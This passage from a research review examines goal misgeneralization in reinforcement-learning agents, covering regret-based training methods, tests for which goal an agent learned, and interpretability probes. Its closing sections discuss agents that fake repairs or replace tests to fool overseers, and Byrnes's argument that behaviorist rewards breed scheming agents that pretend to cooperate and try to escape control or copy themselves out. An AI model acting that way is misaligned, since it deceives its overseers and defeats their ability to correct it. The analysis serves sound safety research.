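The second row assumes that the antagonist collected the coin, and the last two rows assume that the agent itself did so earlier in training. Positive value loss would be about zero in either case, because the agent's only surprise is getting less reward than the critic predicted. Both estimates that use the critic therefore rank this level no higher than an ordinary one that the agent has mastered, even though the designer needs levels like it. The numbers are invented, but the critic that Langosco and colleagues examined did predict high values near the wall whether or not a coin was in view.

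Prioritized level replay originally scored levels by the size of the critic's errors in either direction. That score would prioritize this level at first, but it would fall to zero once the critic had learned to predict no reward there, even if the agent still ignored the coin.

### Why rare levels still count

An agent trained with domain randomization can keep a proxy if the average loss it causes, $\alpha L$, is within the training tolerance $\varepsilon$. Here $\alpha$ is the share of levels that distinguish the proxy from the intended concept, and $L$ is the loss in each of those levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this can't happen if training instead minimizes the agent's regret on the levels where that regret is highest.

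Let $\Lambda$ be a distribution of levels and $G^R(\pi;\Lambda)$ the average regret of policy $\pi$ on levels drawn from it. For each policy, an adversary chooses the distribution with the highest regret. Suppose training finds a policy whose worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest achievable:

$$\max_{\Lambda} G^R(\pi;\Lambda) \leq \min_{\pi'} \max_{\Lambda} G^R(\pi';\Lambda) + \varepsilon.$$

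The theorem states that, whatever levels the agent meets in deployment, its average return there is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible:

$$V^R(\pi;\Lambda^{\text{Deploy}}) \geq \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\Lambda^{\text{Deploy}}) - \varepsilon.$$

The agent's regret in deployment can't exceed its regret on the worst possible levels, which is at most $\varepsilon$ above the lowest achievable worst-case regret. That minimum is zero because an agent that can see the whole level could in principle play every level perfectly, so regret in deployment is at most $\varepsilon$.

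The share $\alpha$ doesn't appear in the result. Suppose following the proxy lowers the return by 0.5 in each distinguishing level, the tolerance is 0.02, and one training level in a thousand is distinguishing. Under domain randomization, the proxy lowers the average return by 0.0005, far below the tolerance. An adversary would choose only distinguishing levels, where the agent's regret is 0.5, or 25 times the tolerance.

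The theorem also rules out agents that follow the proxy only some of the time. If a mouse ignores the cheese in a tenth of the distinguishing mazes, domain randomization dilutes the loss further, while an adversary would choose those mazes. However, a proxy can remain after training if the loss from following it never exceeds $\varepsilon$ in any level, as with a short detour for a useless key.

The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

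- The adversary can choose any level in the environment, and the agent can train there.
- The reward is correct in the distinguishing levels.
- The agent can observe everything that matters about a level.
- The adversary finds the worst levels. If it falls short of the maximum regret by up to $\eta$, the bound loosens from $\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon + \eta$.
- Training actually reaches a policy with nearly the lowest worst-case regret.

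The last assumption is demanding because a tolerance of 0.02 on the worst levels is much harder to achieve than the same tolerance on average. The theorem therefore shifts the difficulty from finding the proxies to making the training succeed. As Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, the usual guarantees for these methods hold only at equilibrium, and nothing ensures that training will reach it.

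### Results in three mazes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested robust replay and ACCEL in the same three games where domain randomization had needed distinguishing cases in 1% to 10% of levels. They ran each method with exact regret, which a program calculated, and with the estimate based on the highest return so far. In both methods, the adversary was a buffer of 4,096 levels with rules for updating it. The generator produced the same shares of distinguishing levels as before.

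In the corner game, when 1% of levels were distinguishing, domain randomization still produced agents that went for the corner, but all four combinations of method and estimate worked. Some also worked when the share was lower. Robust replay with estimated regret was generally the least reliable.

ACCEL with exact regret did best, and was robust in all three games at every positive share of distinguishing cases tested, down to 0.001%. At that lowest share, given the length of training, the generator would have produced only about 16 distinguishing mazes in each run of the two cheese games.

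Editing explains how so few mazes could be enough. The edits changed the walls and the mouse's starting position but left the cheese where it was, so they couldn't turn other levels into distinguishing ones. But once a maze with the cheese far from the corner was in the buffer, ACCEL could make many variants of it. The mouse also had high regret in these variants, so they stayed in the buffer until it learned to find the cheese.

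In nearly every case, distinguishing levels made up a larger share of each adversary's choices than of the generator's output, which supports the theory's account of why the method works. Marking the dish on more grids had made domain randomization less reliable, but it hardly changed this amplification or the performance of the regret-based methods.

The search makes training slower, because the agent has to play levels it doesn't learn from. In the cheese games, training took about 80 minutes instead of 40 on the same processor, and in keys and chests about 110 instead of 60.

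The agents still fell short of the theoretical guarantee. When the cheese was placed in different parts of a maze, agents trained with more advanced methods usually had fewer blind spots, but they still had some.

### Levels the search can't reach

When the generator produced no distinguishing levels, robust replay had none to store, and neither did the version of ACCEL whose edits left the cheese in place. When distinguishing levels were extremely rare, most combinations of method and estimate still failed.

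Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared several kinds of edit. In one version of ACCEL, the last edit to each maze placed the cheese at random with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise put it back in the corner. Most copies of a distinguishing maze therefore became ordinary mazes, and this version did worse than the one that never moved the cheese. In another version, the last edit always moved the cheese to a random place. This filled the buffer with distinguishing mazes even when the generator produced none, and this version could prevent goal misgeneralization in that condition.

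If the program can move every object, it can move the cheese out of the corner even if the designer never suspected that the agent was heading for the corner itself. But the search can only separate the intended concept from proxies that the generator or the edits vary, so its coverage still depends on the designer's choices. In CoinRun, for example, an adversary can't discover that the agent is just going right if no edit can move the coin.

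A program that can move every object could also generate levels by placing each object independently at random, as in a crossed design. For a single proxy such as the corner, most of these levels would separate the proxy from the intended concept without any search. A search is more useful when the distinguishing levels require an unusual combination of features that random placement would rarely produce.

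### When a poor estimate makes things worse

In the keys and chests game, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than domain randomization. This was the only game in which the estimate failed to make the adversary favour distinguishing levels. ACCEL worked well there with exact regret, so the poor result came from the estimate.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues think the estimate failed because an agent is unlikely to earn a high return by chance in a level with ten keys and only three chests. Suppose the best possible return in such a level is 2.9, but the agent always detours for extra keys and has never earned more than 2.6. If it now averages 2.6, its estimated regret is 0, although its true regret is 0.3. In an ordinary level with ten chests, the agent might also average 2.6 but have earned 2.8 in a lucky episode, for an estimated regret of 0.2. The program then stores the ordinary level and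 discards the distinguishing one.

ACCEL suffered more from this error than robust replay did, probably because its edits multiplied the wrongly chosen levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues hope that more capable AI systems will also be better adversaries that can find or build rare distinguishing levels more easily. ACCEL's result is a reason for caution, because a more powerful search can make things worse when it maximizes the wrong score.

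Using exact regret instead is rarely possible. Even in this small game, the program had to compare 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and opening chests for each level.

The estimates MaxMC and positive value loss also do badly in a setting that has nothing to do with proxies. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) tested them on a simulated robot that had to find its way to a goal using laser distance readings. The test compared scores across 2,500 levels, spread evenly from those the robot always failed to those it always solved. MaxMC was slightly higher for levels that the robot solved more often, so it favoured levels where the robot had little left to learn. Positive value loss was only weakly related to how much the robot could still learn. The researchers suspect that the critic couldn't predict returns accurately because the robot saw so little of its surroundings.

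An alternative to scoring levels by regret is to score them by learnability, $p(1-p)$, where $p is the probability that the agent solves the level. Learnability is highest when the agent succeeds half the time. By default, the method tests the agent on 5,000 random levels and keeps the 1,000 with the highest learnability. It then trains the agent for 50 rounds on an equal mixture of these and new random levels before testing again. This produced more robust agents than domain randomization or the standard regret-based methods in four settings.

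For a designer worried about proxies, learnability has a serious drawback. The following table compares it with regret in solvable levels where success earns 1 point and failure 0, ignoring the discount for delay:

| Success rate | Regret | Learnability |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A mouse that always runs to the corner never reaches cheese on the other side of the maze. The learnability of that maze is zero, so the program would give it no priority and would favour mazes where the mouse sometimes finds the cheese on its way to the corner. Practice in these mazes might gradually teach the mouse to look for cheese farther away, or it might only teach the mouse to pick up cheese along its usual route. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues published their results, nobody had tested whether training for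 learnability prevents goal misgeneralization.

Rutherford and colleagues' results still support using regret where a designer can measure it. In the robot task, they also tried choosing levels by $1-p$, which is close to the true regret when all the levels are solvable. With only solvable levels, this score was the only alternative that matched learnability both on the robot's worst levels and on a set of difficult levels designed by hand. When they allowed unsolvable levels, it worked badly because the program prioritized levels the robot could never solve.

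### When the worst levels can't be improved

Even an exact measure of regret can make learning stall if the agent can't see everything that matters. Beukman and colleagues illustrate this with a T-shaped maze with a goal at the end of one arm. The agent gets 1 point for choosing the correct arm and loses 1 for choosing the other, but it can't see which is correct. The best it can do is guess, for an average return of 0. An agent that knew the correct arm would get 1, so the guessing agent has a regret of 1 that no training can remove.

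Suppose the adversary can also choose ordinary mazes, where the goal is worth up to 0.9 points. Regret in these mazes is at most 0.9, so the adversary keeps choosing T-shaped mazes and the agent never learns to solve the ordinary ones. If the ordinary mazes include the distinguishing cases, the agent could keep following its proxy indefinitely.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues' theorem has a weaker version for such environments. The agent's shortfall in deployment can exceed $\varepsilon$ by as much as the difference between the lowest achievable worst-case regret and the lowest achievable regret in deployment. Here the first is 1, and the second is 0 if deployment has only ordinary mazes. The agent could therefore fall short by 1 point, which is more than an ordinary maze is worth, so the theorem guarantees nothing about its performance in that deployment.

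Beukman and colleagues confirmed the effect in several experiments using exact regret. In one game, an agent had to pull the correct one of 64 levers, and the adversary decided whether to show it the answer. Hiding the answer also multiplied the reward or penalty by ten. An agent that guesses at random has a regret of about 19.7 when the answer is hidden and at most 2 when it is visible. Robust replay therefore trained the agent almost entirely with hidden answers, and the agent failed even when the answer was visible.

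The remedy, ReMiDi, searches in stages. It first trains the agent on the levels with the highest regret for a fixed time. It then starts a new buffer and rejects any level that the agent can't tell apart from those in the first. In this stage, it updates the agent only in situations that couldn't have arisen in the earlier levels, so that the agent keeps what it has learned. The process can continue for several more stages. In the lever game, the ReMiDi agent guessed as well as the other agent when the answer was hidden and chose correctly every time it was visible.

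ReMiDi depends on knowing which situations could have arisen in the earlier levels. The experimenters could calculate this exactly in their environments, but it would be difficult in a complicated one. Where the environment allows it, a simpler precaution is to keep the adversary from controlling anything the agent can't observe.

Beukman and colleagues designed their experiments to produce this problem, but note that it hasn't been a major obstacle in many earlier tests. One reason is that agents could do well in every level of those tests. Another is that the usual estimates of regret are too inaccurate to consistently pick out the same hopeless levels. Better estimates would therefore help in games like keys and chests but could make stalling more common elsewhere.

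### Beyond small mazes

A search in a larger environment needs a wide supply of levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that these could come from world models, which are networks that learn to predict how an environment will respond to an agent's actions. Rutherford and colleagues suggest that world models could also supply the extra practice needed to score levels. However, a world model can inherit correlations from its training data. If it learned only from recordings of CoinRun with the coin at the right-hand end, it might not produce a level with the coin elsewhere, or might wrongly predict what happens when the agent reaches the coin there.

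For language-model agents in simulated software, the best possible return may be easier to find than in a maze. If a program builds a shopping task around a particular item, the designer knows that a perfect agent would buy that item and earn the full reward. The regret of the agent being trained is then its failure rate, so estimating it doesn't require a critic or a second agent. An adversary could reorder the search results or rewrite the descriptions of other items, and an agent that always bought the first result would soon have high regret.

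Such a search would need to check that every edited task still has a solution, because otherwise the adversary would be rewarded for causing failures by removing the requested item from the shop. It would also need to check that the reward still matches the customer's request. If an edit to another item's description made that item fit the request too, the agent could lose reward for buying it, and training would then discourage a sensible purchase.

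## Testing which concept was learned

A designer can vary features, edit cases or search for difficult levels and still end up with an agent that follows the proxy. The agent's score on ordinary levels won't reveal this, because following the proxy earns full reward there. The designer has to hold out test levels in which the target and the proxy call for different actions, and count how often the agent reaches the target, the proxy or neither. The designer then compares these counts with those expected from an agent that couldn't see the target.

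### Failures of skill and failures of goal

An agent that misses the coin may be heading for the wall, or it may have fallen into lava on its way to the coin. Langosco and colleagues therefore counted these failures separately. Abdel Sadek and colleagues scored agents in distinguishing levels by the proxy reward as well as the target reward. The two scores together suggest what went wrong:

| Target score | Proxy score | Likely explanation |
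|---|---|---|
| High | Low | The agent pursues the target |
| Low | High | The agent pursues the proxy |
| Low | Low | The agent lacks skill, or pursues something else |
| High | High | The agent has time to reach both |

A low score can also mean that the levels are impossible. Abdel Sadek and colleagues had some test mazes with no solution, so they treated the score of agents trained only on distinguishing levels as the highest they could expect.

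An agent with the wrong goal can also seem to lack skill. *CoinRun* (Armstrong and colleagues, 2023) shows a level with monsters near the coin. The standard agent stayed stuck on the left, while an agent retrained to seek the coin jumped straight to it, which ended the level before the monsters mattered. A simple count would record the standard agent's failure as a lack of skill, but the level was harder for that agent because its goal lay beyond the monsters.

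### Successes that are accidents

Armstrong and colleagues trained a standard agent with the coin always at the right-hand end, then tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. The agent got the coin in 59.1% of them. A baseline program that chose at random between moving right, jumping right, and pressing right and down got the coin 55.5% of the time, so most of the trained agent's successes were probably accidents rather than signs that it had learned the target.

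A designer can correct for accidents by calculating how much of the possible improvement over the baseline the agent achieved:

$$\frac{s-b}{m-b},$$

where $s$ is the agent's success rate, $b$ the baseline's and $m$ the best achievable. If the best agent could get the coin in 95% of levels, the standard agent achieved only 9% of the possible improvement.

With so many levels, chance is unlikely to explain the remaining difference of 3.6 percentage points. But the trained agent was also better at avoiding monsters and lava, so it survived longer and bumped into more coins. Armstrong and colleagues think this could account for the whole difference. When they watched the agent play, it went past coins without turning back, and in one level it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

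A better baseline would be an agent as skilled as the trained one but unable to see the coin. Langosco and colleagues' invisible-coin baseline comes closer to this, and even their standard agent did somewhat better than it. The two papers' figures aren't directly comparable because their baselines differ.

The same check is possible outside games. A designer could hide the customer's request from a shopping agent and count how often the agent still buys the right item. If the agent succeeds in 60% of tasks with the request and 55% without it, the request has little effect on what the agent buys.

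### Agent or device

Langosco and colleagues also give a formal definition of goal misgeneralization, based on two possible explanations of a trajectory $\tau$, the sequence of situations and actions in an episode. An "agent" acts to maximize some reward function $R$. A "device" follows a fixed rule $d$ for responding to what it observes, without pursuing a goal. The probability of the trajectory under each explanation is an average over the possible goals or rules:

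$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p_{\text{dev}}(\tau \mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d).$$

Here $\eta$ is the probability we assign to each goal or rule before watching the system. A policy shows goal misgeneralization if it earns little reward in the new environment and $p_{\text{agt}}$ is, on average, higher than $p_{\text{dev}}$. We can also infer which goal it is pursuing, because the probability of a goal $R$ after watching the system is proportional to $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R)$.

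For example, suppose a mouse passes three forks, each with one branch towards the cheese and one towards the corner. A mouse with either goal takes the matching branch 90% of the time, while a device chooses at random. The probability of taking the corner branch all three times is 0.729 for a corner-seeker, 0.001 for a cheese-seeker and 0.125 for the device. If the two goals were equally likely beforehand, the probability of this behavior for an agent is 0.365, about three times that for the device. Given that the mouse is an agent, its goal is 729 times as likely to be the corner as the cheese. If the cheese were in the corner, both goals would lead to the same moves, so no number of episodes could tell them apart.

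Langosco and colleagues tried the definition on a grid of 20 by 20 squares, where each possible goal was to reach a particular square. A device could respond only to the kind of square in front of it. In this table, lower numbers mean a better explanation:

| Behavior | Agent ($-\log p_{\text{agt}}$) | Device ($-\log p_{\text{dev}}$) | Probability of agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
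| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Wanders at random unless it meets a memorized route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The definition classified all four correctly, but the researchers had constructed the paths themselves instead of recording them from a trained network. They acknowledge that choosing sensible prior probabilities for goals is hard and the calculation soon becomes impractical in larger environments. The method also finds only goals that are on its list of candidates. In this grid the list contained individual squares, so it had no entry for "go right".

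### Where the agent fails and what it chooses

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested agents with the cheese in different parts of one maze and made maps that colour each square by the agent's return when the cheese was there. If failures become more common farther from the corner, the corner probably still attracts the agent. If they occur mainly at the end of long, winding routes, poor navigation is a likelier cause. Each published map comes from only one of eight training runs, so a designer would want maps from several runs before trusting a pattern.

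In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked for such patterns across about 5,000 mazes. They studied one of Langosco and colleagues' agents, which had trained with the cheese anywhere in a five-by-five region at the top right. In each maze, they found the square where the routes to the cheese and to the top-right corner split. They used three distances to predict whether the agent would reach the cheese: the straight-line distance from the corner to the cheese, the straight-line distance from that square to the cheese, and the number of steps from that square to the cheese.

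The predictions were right 82.4% of the time, while always predicting success would have been right 71.4% of the time. The straight-line distance from the deciding square still mattered after the researchers controlled for the number of steps, so cheese that was visibly close attracted the agent even when the route was long. The agent seems to have learned both goals, with the maze's layout influencing which one it pursued.

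Forced choices are useful when the target and the proxy are both features of objects, as with the yellow gem and the red line, or the pairs of objects in Brown and Young's mazes. The designer should place the objects at random, because otherwise the agent may just be choosing the nearer one. Moving the preferred object farther away until the agent switches would show how strong the preference is. Small differences mean little, because over 100 episodes an agent with no preference will often split its choices 55 to 45.

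### What behavior doesn't show

These tests measure the actor, the part of the network that chooses actions. In CoinRun, the actor had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to assign high value to the end wall. The agent's behavior alone would not have revealed what the critic had learned, and a designer who examined only the critic would have wrongly predicted that the agent would stop at the wall.

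A proxy learned by the critic doesn't affect a finished agent that acts without using the critic. It could matter if training resumes, because the critic's estimates would again guide the actor's updates. It would matter more in a system that plans by comparing the learned values of possible outcomes. Langosco and colleagues point out that an actor could learn the wrong goal even from a critic that had learned the right values, so checking the critic can't replace testing the agent.

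The critic is easy to misread. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied an earlier CoinRun agent using attribution, which estimates how much each part of an image contributes to a network's output. They concluded that the agent's value function used coins, among other objects. In one frame, the estimated chance of success rose from 95% to 98% because the network apparently mistook a yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin.

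That shape happened to be next to a wall, as the coin is in ordinary levels, so examining the network in those levels can't easily separate the coin's effect from the wall's. Langosco and colleagues separated the two by comparing images with and without a coin, and found that the coin made no discernible difference. The disagreement might also be real, since the two teams used different networks and slightly different versions of the game.

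### Reading a goal from inside the network

Several research groups have looked for goals in a network's activations, the numbers its units produce when processing an input. Mini and colleagues found that 11 of the 128 channels about halfway through the maze network tracked the location of the cheese. Each channel is a grid of activations that roughly corresponds to the maze.

To test whether the agent used these channels, the researchers replaced the activations with those from another maze. The agent's most likely move at the deciding square changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, but in only 11% when the cheese was in the same place. Raising just one of the 32,768 activations at that stage often sent the agent to the corresponding part of the maze. Moving the cheese itself worked even better, so the network must also have tracked the cheese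 in ways the researchers hadn't found.

Finding the target in a network's activations therefore doesn't show that the agent reliably pursues it. This network tracked the cheese and used its location, yet the agent still went to the corner in some mazes. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, a student project on the same kind of agent, found channels near the output that indicated the path to the cheese when the cheese was in the training region. When the cheese was elsewhere, they often indicated the path to the top right corner. Anyone who examined these channels only in ordinary mazes would have misidentified what they represented, so tests of a network's internals need distinguishing cases too.

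The network may also lack a representation of the target. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let a CoinRun agent ask an expert for help when it was uncertain. It asked most often at the right-hand wall, after it had already missed the coin. To see how much the timing of these requests could improve, they trained two helpers on levels with randomly placed coins to decide when the expert should take over. The helper that saw the game image called the expert 11.4% of the time when the coin was in view and never when it wasn't. The helper that saw only the agent's internal activations called the expert mainly near ledges, and less often when the coin was in view (6.1%) than when it wasn't (13.4%).

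Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's activations didn't represent the coin. The evidence is indirect, because asking near ledges was a good strategy anyway. A more direct test would be a probe, a simple model trained to predict something, such as the coin's position, from a network's activations. The difference from the maze agent makes sense, though. Tracking the cheese was useful because its position varied within a small region during training, while a CoinRun agent could succeed by going right. If the network already represents the target, a correction late in training may be enough, as it was for the bird classifiers. Otherwise, the agent probably needs more training on levels that distinguish the target from its proxy.

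Training on varied levels may also make networks easier to interpret. Hilton and colleagues found that agents trained on 100 CoinRun levels had few interpretable features, while those trained on 100,000 had many. The two researchers who judged the features could sometimes guess how many levels an agent had seen. The team called its explanation for the result "highly unproven".

### Goals and values in language models

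*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) applies similar methods to language-model agents, using probes to recover an agent's internal map of a grid and the location of its goal. The researchers can then judge the agent's moves against both this representation and the real grid. This helps separate failures of skill from failures of goal, because a wrong turn may be sensible if the agent's map is wrong.

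A probe's result depends on what it was trained to predict. In *Represented but Not Used* (2026), the probe estimates the value of each possible move. This value is the negative of the shortest distance from the next square to the goal, calculated on the part of the map seen so far. The baseline ranks moves by distance to the goal while ignoring obstacles. If the probe does better than the baseline, the activations contain information about routes that the baseline lacks, but this doesn't show that the agent uses that information. The paper describes a split between values and actions much like the one between critic and actor.

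*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) fits values to the agent's own choices. The method, called inverse reinforcement learning, looks for values that would make the observed actions likely. Let $s'_a$ be the situation that follows action $a$, $\phi(s'_a)$ the network's average activations in that situation, and $\theta$ a list of weights to be fitted. The model of the agent's choices is then

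$$p(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp[\beta\,\theta^\top\phi(s'_a)]}{\sum_{b}\exp[\beta\,\theta^\top\phi(s'_b)]},$$

where $\beta$ sets how consistently the agent picks the highest value. The researchers fit one set of weights to actions chosen without written reasoning and another to actions chosen after it. Because these values come from behavior, they can't independently confirm what the agent is pursuing. If the agent acted only in levels where the target and the proxy coincide, values based on either could fit its choices equally well.

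*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu and Yuksekgonul, 2026) reports that a small set of units carries much of a language model's information about expected reward. Some of these units, called "value neurons," predict how likely the model is to succeed, while "dopamine neurons" track changes in that expectation from step to step. Such units resemble CoinRun's critic more than a stated goal. A unit that predicts success could respond to a proxy, as the critic responded to the wall, so a designer would need to test it in cases where the proxy and the target differ.

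Interpretability methods are not yet reliable enough to replace tests of behavior. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) used probes to try to identify the hidden subgoals behind recorded behavior from the activations of a network processing that behavior. Accuracy rose from 30% to only about 50% around the middle of the network. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) likewise concludes that interpretability can't yet replace comprehensive behavioral tests.

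### What a passed test leaves open

If an agent passes 300 randomly drawn tests without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 1%, but only on levels from the same generator. If the generator moves the coin but always makes it the only yellow object, an agent that seeks yellow things will pass every test. Passing more of these levels would lower the estimated failure rate without making it more likely that the agent had learned the intended concept. The audited certificate for classifiers has the same limitation, since it covers only the listed shortcuts.

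Designers can get some evidence about unlisted proxies by varying one suspected proxy only in the test. If the agent follows that proxy, varying the others in training has not taught it to ignore proxies in general, and it may well be following some that nobody listed. If it doesn't, the result is encouraging, but the agent may not have learned that proxy in the first place. Once designers add the failed levels to training, they need new levels for the next test, because the agent could pass the old ones by learning only those exceptions.

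## Proxies that no training environment can separate

Designers can use more test levels to reveal a proxy and more training levels to remove it, but only if they can create situations where the proxy and the target diverge and reward the agent correctly in them. For some proxies, they can't do both. The hardest case is probably the approval of whoever scores the agent's work.

### When the overseer is fooled

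Suppose a company trains an agent to repair software. An overseer inspects each repair and awards 1 point if the software seems to work. The target is a repair that works, and the proxy is a repair that the overseer approves.

| Repair | Overseer | Reward the designer wants | Reward the agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Approves | 1 | 1 |
| Works | Rejects | 1 | 0 |
| Fails | Approves | 0 | 1 |
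| Fails | Rejects | 0 | 0 |

The target and the proxy diverge only in the middle two rows, and in both the reward follows the proxy. Adding more of these cases would therefore reinforce the model's reliance on the proxy. Moving the coin in CoinRun worked because the game could always detect whether the agent had touched it.

Designers can do better where they know the right answer. They could plant a fault themselves and run hidden checks on the repair, so that work that only looks right to a hurried reviewer gets no reward. This separates the target from the reviewer's approval but leaves passing the hidden checks as a new proxy. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes mentions an agent that gets points when its code passes a set of tests, and that can score just as well by replacing the tests with code that always reports success. No training case can give the agent less reward for satisfying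 whatever check finally determines the reward.

An adversarial search for high-regret cases would make this worse, because its guarantee holds only if the reward is correct. An honest agent scores lower than it could wherever a fake repair would pass, so its measured regret is high in those cases. The search would keep training the agent on them until it learned to fake repairs.

### Byrnes on rewards for outward behavior

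Byrnes makes a much stronger claim about this problem in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025). He argues that "behaviorist" reward functions, which depend only on the agent's visible actions and the state of the world, will eventually produce agents that scheme. Such agents pretend to cooperate while looking for chances to escape control or do something very harmful. Almost all the rewards in use are behaviorist, including the reward models that score language models, because a reward model receives only the text of an answer.

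Byrnes observes that an agent learns to follow rules by sometimes breaking them and losing reward. No overseer catches every violation, especially the borderline ones. The reward therefore usually fits "follow the rules" but always fits "follow the rules unless you can get away with it", and Byrnes expects the agent's motivation to settle on the second. He then expects the agent to generalize from trivial violations to serious ones, such as secretly copying itself onto the internet. A copy outside the laboratory could help the agent get more of almost anything a reward might measure, for instance by buying computing power for its experiments. Byrnes admits that this last step isn't conclusive, because reinforcement learning doesn't generally find the best possible strategy.

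The overseer's error rate matters. Suppose an agent gets 1,000 chances to break a rule. It gains 0.1 points for each violation the overseer misses and loses 1 point for each one the overseer notices, and the overseer would notice in 950 cases. An agent that can tell which cases are safe will break the rule in the other 50 and earn 5 points more than an agent that always obeys, which is only 0.005 points per case. As with rare distinguishing levels, a learner that stops within 0.01 of the best average return could end up with either motivation, depending on its inductive bias. A learner that stops within 0.001 would have to break the rule in at least 40 of the 50 cases.

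This calculation bears on an objection Byrnes considers, that "follow the rules" is simpler than the same rule with an exception. He replies that agents easily learn exceptions that increase their reward. For example, a game-playing system can learn that touching the ghosts in Pac-Man is bad except when they turn blue. He writes that a preference for simplicity could break a tie only if there were no evidence at all for the exception. But a learner that stops short of the optimum can also ignore weak evidence, so simplicity may matter more than he allows. His reply is more convincing for agents that optimize very precisely, which are also the ones he is most worried about.

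Another objection is that overseers can improve as the agent does, perhaps with help from AI assistants. Byrnes grants that assistants might keep an agent from moving very far towards scheming, but he expects them to miss something. A commenter on his post replied that the assistants don't have to be perfect, only good enough that the agent can't systematically exploit them. The commenter also objected that Byrnes treats the scheming system as perfectly capable but assumes every helpful system is flawed. Byrnes revised this part of the post but kept his conclusion. He stresses that he is describing what the agent would want to do, whether or not it ever gets the chance. For example, a child who enjoys climbing trees may sincerely want to go to space, and it is much easier to keep the child on Earth than to prevent the wish.

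The same discussion also considered the limited period over which developers reward an agent's actions. A plan to gain power brings no reward unless its benefits arrive within that period, which is usually short for current systems. Byrnes thinks this protection would disappear in an agent that plans as people do, and points to his ten-year-old, who has a thirty-year career plan. Another commenter expects the period to grow to a year or more, because many of the most valuable tasks take that long.

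Byrnes's argument is mainly about brain-like AI, and he extends it to language models only if most of their competence comes to depend on reinforcement learning instead of text prediction. Within that scope, he makes a good case that observers can't distinguish an honest agent from a careful cheat by outward behavior. His case that training must produce the cheat is weaker.

### When two goals fit every training case

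*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* treats the problem formally. Eliciting latent knowledge means training an AI system to honestly report what it believes, including about things its developers can't observe. The paper's general result also applies to agents that don't answer questions.

Let $\mathcal{S}$ be the set of conditions available in training, such as levels with the coin at the right-hand end. Let $U$ be the training objective and $\tilde{U}$ some other goal. The training environment has goal-environment ambiguity between the two if exactly the same policies are best for both under every training condition:

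$$\arg\max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\sigma}[U] = \arg\max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\sigma}[\tilde{U}] \quad \text{for every } \sigma \in \mathcal{S}.$$

The lemma built on this definition requires two further assumptions. The first is that the goals diverge substantially, so that under some condition $\tilde{\sigma}$ outside $\mathcal{S}$, every policy that is best for $\tilde{U}$ does very badly by $U$. The second is that the training method is indifferent between agents that perform optimally in training, meaning that, as far as the developers know, it might produce any of them. The lemma's conclusion is that training may produce an agent that pursues $\tilde{U}$ under new conditions.

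The proof uses an agent that pursues $\tilde{U}$ perfectly everywhere. Because of the ambiguity, this agent also performs optimally by $U$ under every training condition, so training might produce it. Under $\tilde{\sigma}$, however, it does very badly by $U$.

The lemma depends heavily on the indifference assumption, but real learners have inductive biases. The language models that Lovering and colleagues tested learned a target from fully ambiguous data when the target was easier to extract than the shortcut. The lemma rules out only a guarantee of success and gives no probability of failure. In CoinRun, the designer can also avoid this limit by moving the coin, which adds $\tilde{\sigma}$ to the training set.

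That solution fails when the proxy is the evaluator's judgment. Suppose an AI system learns from an engineer's labels to say whether pieces of code are correct. The engineer labels 990 pieces correctly but approves 10 others with subtle faults. If the developers leave out those 10, a system that reports the truth and one that predicts the engineer's label both score 990, and by the lemma, training may produce either. If the developers include them, the system that reports the truth still scores 990, while the one that predicts the label scores 1,000.

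The paper proves a theorem for each situation. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, an indifferent training method may produce a system that imitates the evaluator. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, every system that performs optimally there imitates the evaluator. A mistake is learnable if the system's best prediction of the evaluator's answer differs from its best prediction of the truth. Random errors aren't learnable. If the engineer mislabeled a random 10% of the code, the true label would still be the best prediction of the engineer's label, so an honest system would still perform optimally.

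The second theorem also assumes that the system's answers affect nothing except its reward and that the best answer depends on the state of the world. The whole paper assumes that developers and system describe the world with the same set of variables, which might not be true of a very capable system. The requirement of optimal performance matters most in practice, because ten learnable mistakes in 1,000 cases change the average score by only 0.01, and a real learner could miss a difference that small. Nobody seems to have measured whether networks find "what is true" or "what the engineer would say" easier to learn, so it is unclear whether their inductive bias would help or hurt.

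### Situations that nobody can stage

Some distinguishing cases are too dangerous to create. To learn whether an agent would copy itself out of a laboratory, the designer would have to give it a real opportunity to do so. Training normally corrects a bad plan after the agent has carried it out. Byrnes points out in *Reward Function Design* that this correction comes too late if the plan is to escape or to edit the reward function.

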